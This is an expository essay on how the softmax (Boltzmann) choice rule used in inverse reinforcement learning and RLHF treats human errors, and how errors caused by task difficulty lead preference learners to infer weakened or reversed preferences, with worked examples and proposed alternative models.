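# Human errors that depend on task difficulty, and how preference learners misread them

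## The softmax choice rule and what it says about errors

Preference learners are statistical or AI methods that infer what people value from what they choose. Economists infer values from purchases, and AI developers infer them from people's votes on which of two machine-written answers is better. People do not always choose what they value most, so every preference learner needs an account of mistakes. People sometimes choose wrongly because the best option is hard to find, even when a great deal depends on finding it. On the usual account, however, the chance of a mistake depends only on how much the person would lose by making it, and a larger loss makes the mistake less likely.

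In November 2018 the American grandmaster Fabiano Caruana missed a forced win against the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, in the sixth game of their title match. A Norwegian supercomputer had found checkmate in 30 moves according to *World Chess Championship Game 6* (Klein, 2018), or 36 according to *Carlsen-Caruana 6* (McGourty, 2018). The win began with a bishop move, but Caruana moved a knight and the game was drawn, so he missed out on half a point and the lead in the match. Keene, in *The Spectator*, quoted the former champion Garry Kasparov as saying that if Caruana had found the sequence at the board, it would have been time for the arbiters to bring in metal detectors. When Carlsen heard about the bishop move afterwards, he accepted the computer's evaluation without understanding it.

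A shopper who slightly prefers apricot jam to peach might still go home with the peach. She loses very little by this mistake, and the softmax rule explains it well, since someone who values two options almost equally could easily choose either one. Caruana's mistake was much more serious, and nobody supposes that he wanted the draw.

### The rule

The usual account has a standard mathematical form, the softmax choice rule, which AI researchers also call Boltzmann rationality. A person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant:

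$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta v_a)}{\sum_b \exp(\beta v_b)}$$

Here $v_a$ is what option $a$ is worth to the chooser, the sum runs over every option on offer, and the constant β is the precision. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches one. With only two options, everything turns on the value gap, meaning how much better the best option is than the alternative by the chooser's own values:

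$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta \times \text{gap})}$$

When β is 1, a gap of zero gives a coin flip, a gap of 1 gives 27% errors, a gap of 3 gives 5%, and a gap of 6 gives about one error in 400 choices. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling the gap, so a gap of 1 at β = 2 gives 12% errors, the same as a gap of 2 at β = 1. Choices therefore determine only the product of precision and value scale, and a careful person with mild preferences can make the same choices as a careless person with strong ones. Pitis (2026) makes this point about reward learning in general in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*.

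Several fields arrived at the formula separately. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) lists Luce's choice axiom of 1959, McFadden's economic derivation of 1974 and the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, which gave the rule its name in AI. The economists' version adds random noise to each option's value, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this yields the softmax rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the resulting probabilities exactly match those used in machine learning, and that choice becomes optimal as the noise shrinks to zero.

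Pitis justifies the softmax rule with an argument that goes back to Luce. It assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their values, and that better options are chosen more often. For three options a, b and c, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, while the value gap between a and c is the sum of the two smaller gaps. The function that converts gaps into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. The proof is sound, but its premise rules out any effect of difficulty, because it lets the odds depend only on value differences. Pitis also offers the premise as a standard for designing artificial agents and doesn't claim that people meet it.

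*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) defends the rule as a model of people. Suppose a modeller knows only how far a person falls short of the best possible result on average. The softmax rule is then the distribution that adds no further assumptions (the maximum-entropy distribution), and each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. This argument supports the formula reasonably well but supports using one β everywhere poorly, because if people fall further short on one task than on another, it assigns the two tasks different values of β.

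### Where preference learners use it

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward from their actions by inverting a model of how people choose actions given a reward. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, name Boltzmann rationality as one of the most common such models. In the form they give, the value of an action is what it will bring if the person acts perfectly from then on. This assumes a lot in a game like chess, where a move that forces mate in 30 is worth as much as a move that mates at once to a player who cares only about the result. If every other move draws, the rule gives the two winning moves the same probability.

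The other main use is learning from paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. A program then fitted a reward to the answers using the two-option rule, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots on human judgments, typically uses the same formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common version sets β to 1. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a fixed β assumes every judgment is equally reliable.

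Under the plain softmax rule, the predicted error rate approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that real raters keep making some errors however large the gap, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. With β = 1 and a gap of 3, this raises the predicted error rate from 5% to 9%, and it keeps the rate above 5% however large the gap. The correction allows for mistakes when the gap is large, but it assumes the same chance of a random answer in every comparison, whether the clips are easy to judge or nearly impossible.

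### Equal gaps, equal errors

All these versions imply that, with the same options on offer, two tasks with equal value gaps must have equal error rates. Experiments can test this implication. A choice model with this property, one precision for every task, is a constant-noise model.

Under the softmax rule, the error rate also depends on the number of options. With β = 1, an option that beats its single rival by 3 is passed over 5% of the time, but 33% of the time when there are ten rivals of that same lower value. A chess position with many legal moves should therefore produce more errors than a choice between two jars even if the rule is right, so a fair comparison needs the same number of options in each task. Pitis points out that with only two options the argument from odds does not require an exponential, because any increasing function of the gap would satisfy the premise. If people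 err more on one of two tasks with equal gaps, that counts against every such function, and against the version with a tenth of choices made at random, so a better-fitting curve would not help.

Task difficulty could make error rates differ even when the value gaps are equal. It is how hard the best option is to compute, perceive or remember, with the value gap held fixed. A customer comparing phone tariffs has to compute which plan is cheaper from the monthly fee, the price per gigabyte and the amount of data used. Someone who dresses before dawn may put on one navy sock and one black one because they can't see the difference in the dark. A diner who loved one dish on a long menu a year ago may order the wrong one from the same menu because they can't remember which it was.

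Sometimes the best option never comes to mind. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a person who needs to cross a city and weighs a taxi against walking, because those have worked before. The person doesn't think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. Cundy and Filan would not want a program to conclude from this that the person likes sitting in taxis.

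A choice can be hard because the options are close in value. Two jams of almost equal appeal are hard to rank, and the softmax rule already predicts many errors there. So if people err more on choices they find hard, that is only weak evidence that difficulty causes errors beyond those the rule predicts, because many of those choices may be close ones. A fair test has to hold the value gap fixed and vary the other sources of difficulty.

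Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give an example using phone plans. The original plan costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. One alternative costs $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte, and another costs $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte. For a customer who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month, the original plan comes to $61.46 and each alternative to $50.16, so switching to either saves $11.30. The $11 plan is easy to judge because its fee is only five cents higher and each gigabyte costs a dollar less. To see that the $32 plan is just as good, the customer has to weigh $21.05 in extra fees against $32.35 in savings on data. A constant-noise model gives the same error rate for both comparisons with the original plan. Shubatt and Yang expect more errors in the second because it requires a larger tradeoff between features.

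*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) makes the same distinction for people who judge AI answers. Some comparisons are hard because the two answers are close in value. Others are hard because a large difference in value is hidden, as when one answer is fluent but subtly misleading. Votes may split nearly evenly in both cases, and the Bradley–Terry model then treats both as small differences in value. This can lead to misattribution, in which a preference learner explains an error caused by difficulty as a weaker, absent or opposite preference.

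### Why the right answer has to be known

To count errors, an observer has to know which choices were wrong. Someone who sees a shopper put peach jam in the basket cannot tell whether the shopper likes peach or picked it by mistake. Watching for a year might not settle it, because a shopper who buys peach every time could like peach, or could like apricot and keep misreading the labels. In *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong make the general argument that observing an agent's behaviour cannot resolve what it wants if nobody knows how rational it is.

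A known-answer task avoids this problem because the correct choice does not depend on the person's tastes. In chess, the rules determine whether a move throws away a win. In the laboratory, experimenters can set how much each good is worth to the participant, as Shubatt and Yang do. This also helps with the gap, because if every right answer earns the same payment, easy and hard problems carry the same stakes, at least in money. A participant who gives up might still have preferred rest to the payment, since hard thinking can be unpleasant. Raising the payment partly tests this, because errors that come from saving effort should become rarer as the reward grows.

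Even researchers who care only about tastes need some cases with known answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that estimating a rater's β requires a calibration reward, meaning some comparisons whose values are already known. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the stronger claim that if the softmax rule cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, it cannot be used to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. "Cannot" may be too strong, since a wrong model sometimes gives a right answer. But if the rule fails when the reward is known, there is little reason to trust it when the reward is unknown. This inference assumes some similarity between the two settings, and a person who miscalculates a chess endgame may not make the same kind of error when judging jams.

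Evidence on difficulty differs mainly in how much of the right answer an observer knows. For chess endgames with few pieces, computers have worked out the result of every legal move, and for laboratory puzzles, the designers set the answer. If one gamble is better than another in every respect, choosing the worse one is an error; otherwise the choice may reflect a taste for risk. When people rate AI answers, a checker can establish that one answer contains a false statement, but which answer has the better tone is up to the rater.

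## How constant noise turns hard choices into false preferences

A participant in an experiment has to open one of two boxes. One holds a prize, the other is empty, and she can work out which is which by solving a puzzle on the lids. In one task the puzzle is easy and she opens the right box 95% of the time. In another it is hard and she opens the right box only 60% of the time. The prize is worth 10 to her in both tasks, and an empty box is worth nothing. A preference learner is given her choices and the locations of the prizes, but not how much she wanted them. If it assumes the same precision for both tasks, it will infer that she wants the hard task's prize about a seventh as much as the easy task's.

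This follows from the softmax rule in two steps. With two options, the rule makes the log-odds of a correct choice (the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) equal to the precision times the gap. If precision varies with the task, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \beta(\text{task}) \times \text{gap}$$

The learner estimates the left-hand side from her choices and divides it by the single β it assumes:

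$$\text{inferred gap} = \text{true gap} \times \frac{\beta(\text{task})}{\beta}$$

Being right 95% of the time on the easy task gives log-odds of 2.94, and being right 60% of the time on the hard task gives 0.41. Suppose both prizes are worth 10, but the experimenter tells the learner only the easy prize's value. The learner then sets β to 0.294, which is correct for the easy task. On the hard task, the precision of the person choosing is really 0.041, but the learner divides 0.41 by 0.294 and values the prize at about 1.4. If the experimenter gave only the hard prize's value instead, the learner would set β to 0.041 and value the easy prize at about 73. Either way, the learner's values for the two prizes differ by a factor of about seven.

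The estimate does harm once a program acts on it. Suppose the program can give her either the hard task's prize or a voucher worth 3 to her, which it has valued correctly from another easy task. It gives her the voucher, which leaves her 7 worse off than the prize would have. It ranked the two in the wrong order even though she chose the better box more often than not in every task. People can likewise seem to dislike an option whose value is merely hard to work out, and with gambles this can look like risk aversion.

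### Shrinkage and reversal

In a single choice between two options, pure noise can shrink the inferred preference but cannot reverse it. The precision β is never negative, so the log-odds never have the opposite sign to the gap. If β is zero, the person picks at random and the learner infers indifference. The result also holds without the softmax formula, as long as the noise favours each option equally often. The person would choose the better option without noise, and only noise that favours the worse one can change that, so she still chooses the better option at least half the time.

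*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that lopsided noise can average zero and still make someone choose the worse option most of the time. For instance, a shopper might value apricot jam at 1 more than peach. On six visits out of ten she overrates the peach by 2, and on the other four she underrates it by 3. Her errors average zero, but she buys peach on those six visits, and a learner that assumes symmetric noise will infer that she prefers it. The paper points out that noise of this shape arises naturally in some popular models, and proposes using response times to guard against it.

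With three options, even symmetric noise can produce a reversal. Suppose one option is clearly worth 1, and the other two are worth nothing but are so hard to judge that a person's estimate of each is almost as likely to be above 1 as below it. She picks the first option only when both estimates fall below 1, which happens about a quarter of the time. Each of the others gets about three-eighths of her choices, so a constant-noise model would rank the best option last.

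Systematic error can reverse the inferred preference even when there are only two options. If the puzzle on the lids contains a trap, so that she opens the right box only 30% of the time, the log-odds of her choosing correctly are −0.85. The learner, still using a β of 0.294, infers that the prize is worth −2.9 to her and that she would rather have an empty box. A program acting on this estimate would try to keep the prize away from her.

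Real people make mistakes like this. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, report a choice between two gambles. The first pays $6 with a 5% chance, $91 with a 3% chance and $99 with a 92% chance. The second pays $6 with a 2% chance, $8 with a 3% chance and $99 with a 95% chance. Most people choose the first, which is a mistake because the second is at least as good on every ticket if the same hundred tickets decide both payoffs. On two tickets both gambles pay $6, on three the first pays $6 and the second $8, on three more the first pays $91 and the second $99, and on the remaining 92 both pay $99. The second gamble is worth only 30 cents more on average, so a constant-noise model could explain a nearly even split, but it could not explain a majority for the first unless people wanted less money.

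Errors of this kind can also persist after practice. In the two experiments of *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, participants practised switching between the short description of a gamble and a longer one that shows the tickets side by side. Afterwards, they chose the worse gamble only slightly less often.

### Whether more data would help

Averaging over many choices does not cancel out the participant's errors, because the learner uses how often she is wrong to infer how much she wants the prize. If someone weighs a parcel a thousand times on shaky scales, the errors cancel and the average approaches the true weight. The learner has no such readings of the participant's preference, only a list of her right and wrong choices.

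More choices only make the estimate of her error rate more precise. If she is right in 60 of 100 hard puzzles, the learner's 95% confidence interval for the value of the prize runs from just above 0 to 2.8. With 10,000 puzzles and the same success rate, it runs from 1.2 to 1.5. The true value of 10 is outside both intervals, so the extra data have made the learner more confident in a wrong answer. The reply is still right about the order of two options. If the noise is symmetric, enough choices will show which one she prefers, and that is enough for some purposes.

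*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result that separates the order of preferences from their strength. It studies a program that watches someone who is still finding out what is good, such as a film viewer trying different genres. One version assumes only that the viewer has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks to zero. The program can then learn which option is best by guessing that it is whatever she chose last, but it cannot learn how much better that option is than the others. If she picks thrillers every time, she might love thrillers and get nothing from other films, or she might like all films equally, and the program cannot tell which is true however long it watches.

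In the other version, the viewer chooses by the softmax rule with a known β, and her estimates of the options converge on their true values. The program can then recover the strength of her preferences by taking the logarithm of how often she chose each option, subtracting the average of these logarithms and dividing by β. As she makes more choices, its average error tends to zero.

The two versions differ in what they assume about mistakes. If a viewer eventually stops making mistakes, her choices reveal only her favourite. A softmax viewer keeps choosing worse options at a rate that depends on how much worse they are. The program can infer the size of those differences from her choices, but only if its β is right. If its β is seven times too large, every difference it infers will be seven times too small, however long it watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues themselves note that the softmax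 rule fits badly with the limits on human reasoning, because a perfect softmax chooser would have to know the value of every option exactly.

### Many explanations for the same choices

Choices determine only the product of precision and value gap, so econometricians usually set precision, which they call the scale parameter, to 1. In 1993, Swait and Louviere pointed out that two groups' estimated weights can therefore differ because the groups want different things or because one group's choices are noisier. They proposed checking whether one group's weights are all the same multiple of the other's, as they would be if only the noise differed.

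Suppose rail passengers who use a clear timetable have estimated weights of −0.10 per minute of travel and −0.40 per pound of fare, while those who use a confusing one have weights of −0.05 and −0.20. Both pairs imply that a passenger would pay 25 pence to save a minute, because confusion that affects time and money equally leaves the ratio of the weights unchanged. But the smaller weights might also come from passengers who care half as much about both, and checking that the weights are proportional cannot rule that out. If the confusing timetable obscures only the fares, for instance with surcharges, only the weight on money shrinks. With weights of −0.10 and −0.20, passengers appear willing to pay 50 pence to save a minute, twice the true figure.

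A good fit doesn't show that the inferred values are right, either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme example, in which a modeller sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reward fits any behaviour perfectly, but it generally differs from the true reward and can fail to predict what the person would do in new conditions. The choice of noise model can also change which theory the data support. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work by Buschena and Zilberman on choices between gambles. The data favoured alternatives to expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, when the noise had to be equal everywhere, but no alternative improved on the standard theory when the noise could vary.

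All this assumes the softmax rule. Mindermann and Armstrong drop that assumption and ask what can be inferred from behaviour if people might plan in any way at all. They call whatever turns a person's goals into actions, flaws included, a planner. They show, with a proof they call trivial, that any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because a planner could ignore the goal and produce that behaviour regardless. They also find that a learner cannot solve this problem by preferring simple explanations, meaning those that the shortest computer programs can describe. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.

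Another explanation reverses both the goal and the planner. Someone who wants the prize and usually finds it behaves exactly like someone who hates the prize and usually fails to avoid it. The reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so a learner cannot use simplicity to choose between the two explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, but this is only a conjecture, and the problem posed by the reversed explanation does not depend on it. They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about goals or planning that it cannot get from observation alone.

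The problem occurs in practice as well as in proofs. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) used a neural network to infer both the planners and the rewards of simulated agents moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted or overconfident. When the network began with no assumption about competence, acting on its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this method was the best at predicting the agents' moves in new grids. For an agent that planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves, against 64% for the next best method. When Shah and colleagues instead began by training the network to imitate a perfect planner, which builds in the assumption that the agents are roughly competent, acting on the inferred rewards earned 86% of the maximum.

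### What can break the tie

The most direct remedy is a task with a known answer. If the learner is given that both prizes are worth 10, it can solve for her precision in each task, 0.294 and 0.041. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* similarly fixes the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, which gives precision a definite value. Applying that value to other tasks assumes that she errs in the same way there. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

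They also tested the method by training their network on 7,000 grids with known rewards, from which it learned how the agents planned, and then having it infer the rewards in 1,000 others. Acting on the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum, compared with 79.7% when the network assumed softmax choice. However, the simulated agents were designed to plan the same way in every grid, as the method assumes. The learner with the two boxes also had a known-answer task, but it went wrong because that task was easy and the other was hard. Known-answer tasks help only if they are as difficult as the tasks the learner has to interpret, or if the learner can adjust for the difference.

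A learner can adjust for difficulty by letting precision depend on measured features of the task, such as the number of steps in the puzzle, and keeping those features out of the reward. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, criticise models that try to separate random differences in scale from random differences in taste, and argue that any better fit comes from more flexible distributions. They exempt models that tie scale to something measured, but warn that even these can mistake a difference in taste for a difference in scale. The method assumes that the feature affects how well people choose and not what they want. This is plausible for the size of the print on a label, but less so for the number of steps, because some people dislike long puzzles and the learner would treat that dislike as error. The method also can't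 account for traps, where most people choose the worse option, because no precision of zero or more can produce that pattern.

Comparing people who share a goal provides another source of evidence. If an expert opens the right box 95% of the time and a beginner 60%, and both want the prize equally, the difference must come from skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) develops a method for groups in which nobody acts perfectly. Someone sets limits in advance on how far each person may fall short of the best result, and the method looks for all the rewards consistent with those limits. It needs no model of noise, but if people do worse on a hard task than the limits allow, it rules out the true reward. Adding people also doesn't help when most of them make the same mistake, as they do with the gamble that has the $91 prize.

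Pooling the choices of people with different goals can make easy choices look difficult. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses a snack experiment in which 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. For a single person with constant noise, the last figure should be above 84%. The lower figure could mean that KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare, but people who never make mistakes could also produce these numbers if 39% of them liked fruit snacks best and the rest preferred KitKat. In this experiment and another in which people judged how similar images were, Si found that differences between people explained the choices better than difficulty did.

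Repeated choices by the same person avoid this confusion. Suppose she picks A over B nine times in ten, and B over C nine times in ten. Under the softmax rule the odds multiply, so she should pick A over C with odds of 81 to 1, or about 99% of the time. If she does so only 60% of the time, constant noise cannot explain her choices. This test does not require knowing the right answer. Si shows that a mixture of people with different tastes and constant noise could not produce this pattern either.

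The test assumes that her tastes stay the same and that she isn't just repeating an answer she remembers. It also needs a great many choices from each person, which Si notes researchers can rarely collect. Even with enough choices, it can miss a systematic error, because someone who makes the same mistake every time chooses consistently.

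## Ways to write difficulty into a choice model

A preference learner that stops assuming constant noise needs another account of how difficulty leads to mistakes. Researchers have proposed many, most of which belong to one of five families. The two simplest add noise, one to hard tasks and the other to options that are hard to judge. The other three assume that people who can't work everything out fall back on what they expected, search only part of the way, or give attention only where it seems worthwhile. The choice between families matters because a learner can correct for extra noise by adjusting β, but no adjustment of β will help if a person regularly picks the worse option.

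### Precision that varies with the task

The smallest change to the softmax rule replaces the constant β with a function of x, the measured features of the task:

$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(x) \times \text{gap})}$$

For someone choosing insurance, the features might be the number of clauses in the policies or the size of the print. The model assumes that a hard task makes every option harder to judge by the same amount. As β falls, choices spread more evenly across the options, but the best option is still chosen most often, however many options there are. Enke and Shubatt (2023) point out in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* that in a choice between a gamble and a safe payment, the extra noise looks like caution when the gamble is worth more and like a taste for risk when the safe payment is worth more. A real dislike of risk would count against the gamble in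 both cases.

In an early version, *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, Swait and Adamowicz set the precision β to exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²), where H is the entropy of the choice. H is zero when one option is certain to win and largest when all are equally attractive. They fitted this model to ten sets of real and hypothetical choices, including yogurt purchases, commuting in São Paulo and sites for hunting moose, and could reject a constant β in eight of them. However, H is also high when the options are close in value, where the plain softmax rule already predicts many errors. For yogurt, their estimates imply that β falls to about a third of its starting value as H rises, then climbs to 11 times its starting value if all three yogurts are equally attractive. Swait and Adamowicz expected an upturn, since people have little to disagree about when options are nearly identical.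 But the upturn means that H does not measure how difficulty varies among choices with the same gap in value.

Another version measures how different the two options are. In He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, the chance of choosing option a over option b is

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = F\!\left(\frac{v_a - v_b}{d(a,b)}\right)$$

where F is an increasing function and d is a distance that grows as the options become less alike. Shubatt and Yang's model of the phone plans has this form, with a distance that grows with the tradeoffs between features. He and Natenzon illustrate the idea with a known-answer task from 1969, in which Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which were equal in area. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but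 only 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. The difference in area was the same, yet the softmax rule would need a β about two and a half times as high for the similar pair.

### Noise attached to each option

Difficulty may belong to the options themselves. A person choosing between two insurance policies might estimate the value of each one separately and take the one with the higher estimate. If her errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, then

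$$P(\text{better option}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 1, she chooses correctly 92% of the time if both σ are 0.5, and 64% of the time if both are 2. In Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, σ grows with an option's complexity. It also shrinks as the person takes more independent looks at the option. Four looks at each policy would halve σ from 2 to 1 and raise her success rate from 64% to 76%.

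This model and the distance model can both fit the rectangle results yet predict different choices for a new pair. Suppose the noise depends only on shape. Independent errors can then explain the 85% and the 67% only if the oddly shaped rectangle is hard to judge by itself. Two rectangles of that shape, with the same difference in area as before, should be even harder to compare, and people should pick the larger one about 63% of the time. The distance model predicts a figure nearer 85%, because two rectangles of the same shape are easy to compare.

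The disagreement disappears if errors can be correlated. Someone who overestimates tall rectangles will overestimate both members of a tall pair, and the two mistakes cancel when she compares the rectangles. He and Natenzon show that the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates is a distance, so a model that attaches noise to each option is a case of their model when similar options share errors.

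With two options, the noise only moves the choice probabilities closer together. With three or more, an inferior option that is hard to judge can take choices from better ones, which is why the best of three options was chosen least often in the earlier example. No β(x) could produce this pattern. Salant and Spenkuch show that the effect on the other good options reverses if people settle for the first option that seems good enough.

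### Values pulled towards an expectation

People often have some idea of what an option is worth before they examine it, and a sensible person relies on that idea more when her examination is unreliable. Suppose she expects insurance policies to be worth $v_0$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$, and her reading y of a particular policy has an error of standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule gives her the estimate

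$$\hat v = w\,y + (1-w)\,v_0, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2}$$

The harder the policy is to read, the smaller w becomes and the closer her estimate stays to what she expected. The same arithmetic applies if she starts from a default figure, such as the value of last year's policy, and gives it a fixed weight.

A chooser who expects policies to be worth 5, with a standard deviation of 2, might compare a complicated policy worth 9 with a simple one worth 7. Her readings of their values are noisy, with σ = 4 for the complicated policy and σ = 1 for the simple one. She gives her reading of the complicated policy a weight of 0.2 and her prior expectation the rest, so her estimate averages 5.8. Her reading of the simple policy gets a weight of 0.8, so that estimate averages 6.6. She therefore picks the better policy only 24% of the time, whereas she would pick it 69% of the time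 if she compared her raw readings. A preference learner that assumes symmetric noise would conclude that she dislikes complicated policies.

The pull changes direction when the policies are worse than she expected. If the complicated policy is worth 1 and the simple one 3, her estimates average 4.2 and 3.4, and she again makes the wrong choice more often than not, picking the complicated policy 76% of the time. This reversal is worth testing because a real dislike of complexity would count against the complicated policy in both cases.

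Shubatt and Yang find a similar pull when people put a price on something. In their model, difficulty adds only unbiased noise to a direct choice between two options. But when people value a gamble by working down a list of safe payments, their answers drift towards the middle of the list if the gamble is hard to compare with money. They then overvalue small chances of a prize and undervalue large ones. If the experimenter instead names a safe payment and asks what chance of the prize would be just as good, their answers drift towards the middle of the range of chances, and the pattern should reverse. A fixed attitude to small chances would not produce this reversal.

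### A search that stops early

None of these models describes how the person works out the answer. Someone planning several steps ahead may search to some depth d and then choose the best option found so far:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_a V_d(a)$$

Here $V_d(a)$ is how much option $a$ appears to be worth when the chooser looks $d$ steps ahead and roughly guesses the value of everything beyond. If the depth varies between occasions, the probability of choosing an option is the total probability of the depths at which it looks best.

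For instance, a chess player can capture a queen, but the capture allows her opponent to force checkmate on the fifth move. If she looks three moves ahead 80% of the time and six moves ahead the other 20%, she will capture the queen 80% of the time. When she looks only three moves ahead, she isn't torn between the options, because she wins a queen and sees nothing wrong. If the capture were sound, she would make no mistake, even if the game were just as long and the position just as complicated. So errors depend on whether the first few steps are misleading, as well as on how many steps there are.

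A larger prize reduces a player's errors only if it makes her search further. If she is already searching as far as she can, she will blunder as often for a large prize as for a small one. Caruana's missed win, for example, was far too deep for a person to search in full, however much was at stake. Under the softmax rule, by contrast, a larger prize always reduces errors. If limited search causes the errors, extra time on the clock should help more than extra money, and players who search to the same depth should make the same mistake.

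A budget can also cover several tasks. Swait and Adamowicz describe a consumer with a fixed amount of mental effort B to divide among all her choices, so that

$$\sum_k E_k \le B$$

where $E_k$ is the effort she spends on choice k. With no effort, all the options look the same and she picks at random. She spends more effort where a good choice brings more benefit, on a dinner perhaps rather than a brand of cola. This implies something that no model of a single task can, namely that a difficult tax form in the morning could cause errors in choosing insurance in the afternoon. Swait and Adamowicz could not observe effort, so they left it out of the model they fitted.

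### Paying for attention

A person may also decide how much to find out before choosing. Economists call her rationally inattentive if she weighs the benefit of knowing more against the effort of learning it. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay show that for a particular measure of this effort, her choices follow a version of the softmax rule.

The cost is based on Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The model subtracts λ from her expected payoff for each unit by which she expects to reduce her uncertainty about what the options are worth. This is like charging her a fee for every yes-or-no question she asks. She can ask about anything, but the total fee rises with how much she learns.

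The derivation first removes the signals she receives. It would be wasteful to pay to distinguish two findings that lead to the same choice, so each option corresponds to a single finding, and the cost depends only on how closely her choices follow the true values. Write $P_i(v)$ for the chance that she picks option i when the true values are v, and $P_i^0$ for how often she picks it on average over everything she thought possible. Raising $P_i(v)$ slightly brings a benefit of $v_i$ and costs an extra $\lambda \log(P_i(v)/P_i^0)$. At the optimum, the benefit minus the extra cost must be the same for every option she might choose, since otherwise she would do better by choosing one of them more often. Solving for the probabilities gives

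$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0 \exp(v_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j P_j^0 \exp(v_j/\lambda)}$$

If the options look alike before she studies them, every $P_i^0$ is the same and cancels, leaving the plain softmax rule with β = 1/λ. Doubling every value has the same effect as halving λ, because she pays more attention when more is at stake.

The weights $P_i^0$ matter when the options do not look alike. Suppose a new insurance policy has a 30% chance of being better than her current one by 1 and a 70% chance of being worse by 1, with λ = 1. She will choose the new policy 7% of the time overall, and only 16% of the time when it is better. Looking closely enough to catch those cases would take more effort than it is worth to her. A learner that applied the plain softmax rule to the cases where the new policy is better by 1 would infer that she thinks it worse by 1.6. The model also predicts that her choices will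 change if new policies in general improve, even when the two policies she is choosing between stay the same. A model whose precision depends only on the features of the task would not predict this.

Matějka and McKay's result is perhaps the best economic argument for the softmax rule, but it gives difficulty almost no role. When the options look alike beforehand and λ is fixed, errors depend only on the differences in value between options. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, trace this to Shannon's measure, under which any two equally likely situations are equally hard to tell apart, however similar they are.

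One example is an experiment in which people see a tilted image and say whether it leans clockwise or anticlockwise. Each correct answer earns the same reward, so the value gap is the same at every tilt. A model with Shannon's cost therefore predicts that people will be as accurate at a tilt of one degree as at forty. In real experiments, people are close to guessing when the tilt is slight and almost always right when it is large, and their answers follow a smooth S-shaped curve between the two.

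Hébert and Woodford replace the single cost with a sum over neighbourhoods, which are sets of situations that are hard to tell apart:

$$\text{cost} = \theta \sum_i c_i \sum_{x \in X_i} q_x\, D(p_x \,\|\, \bar p_i)$$

Here $q_x$ is the probability of situation x, $p_x$ is the set of probabilities of the person's possible answers in that situation, and $\bar p_i$ is the average of these probabilities over the neighbourhood $X_i$. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The constant $c_i$ sets how hard it is to distinguish situations within the neighbourhood, and θ scales the overall cost of attention. If a single neighbourhood contains every situation, the formula reduces to Shannon's cost.

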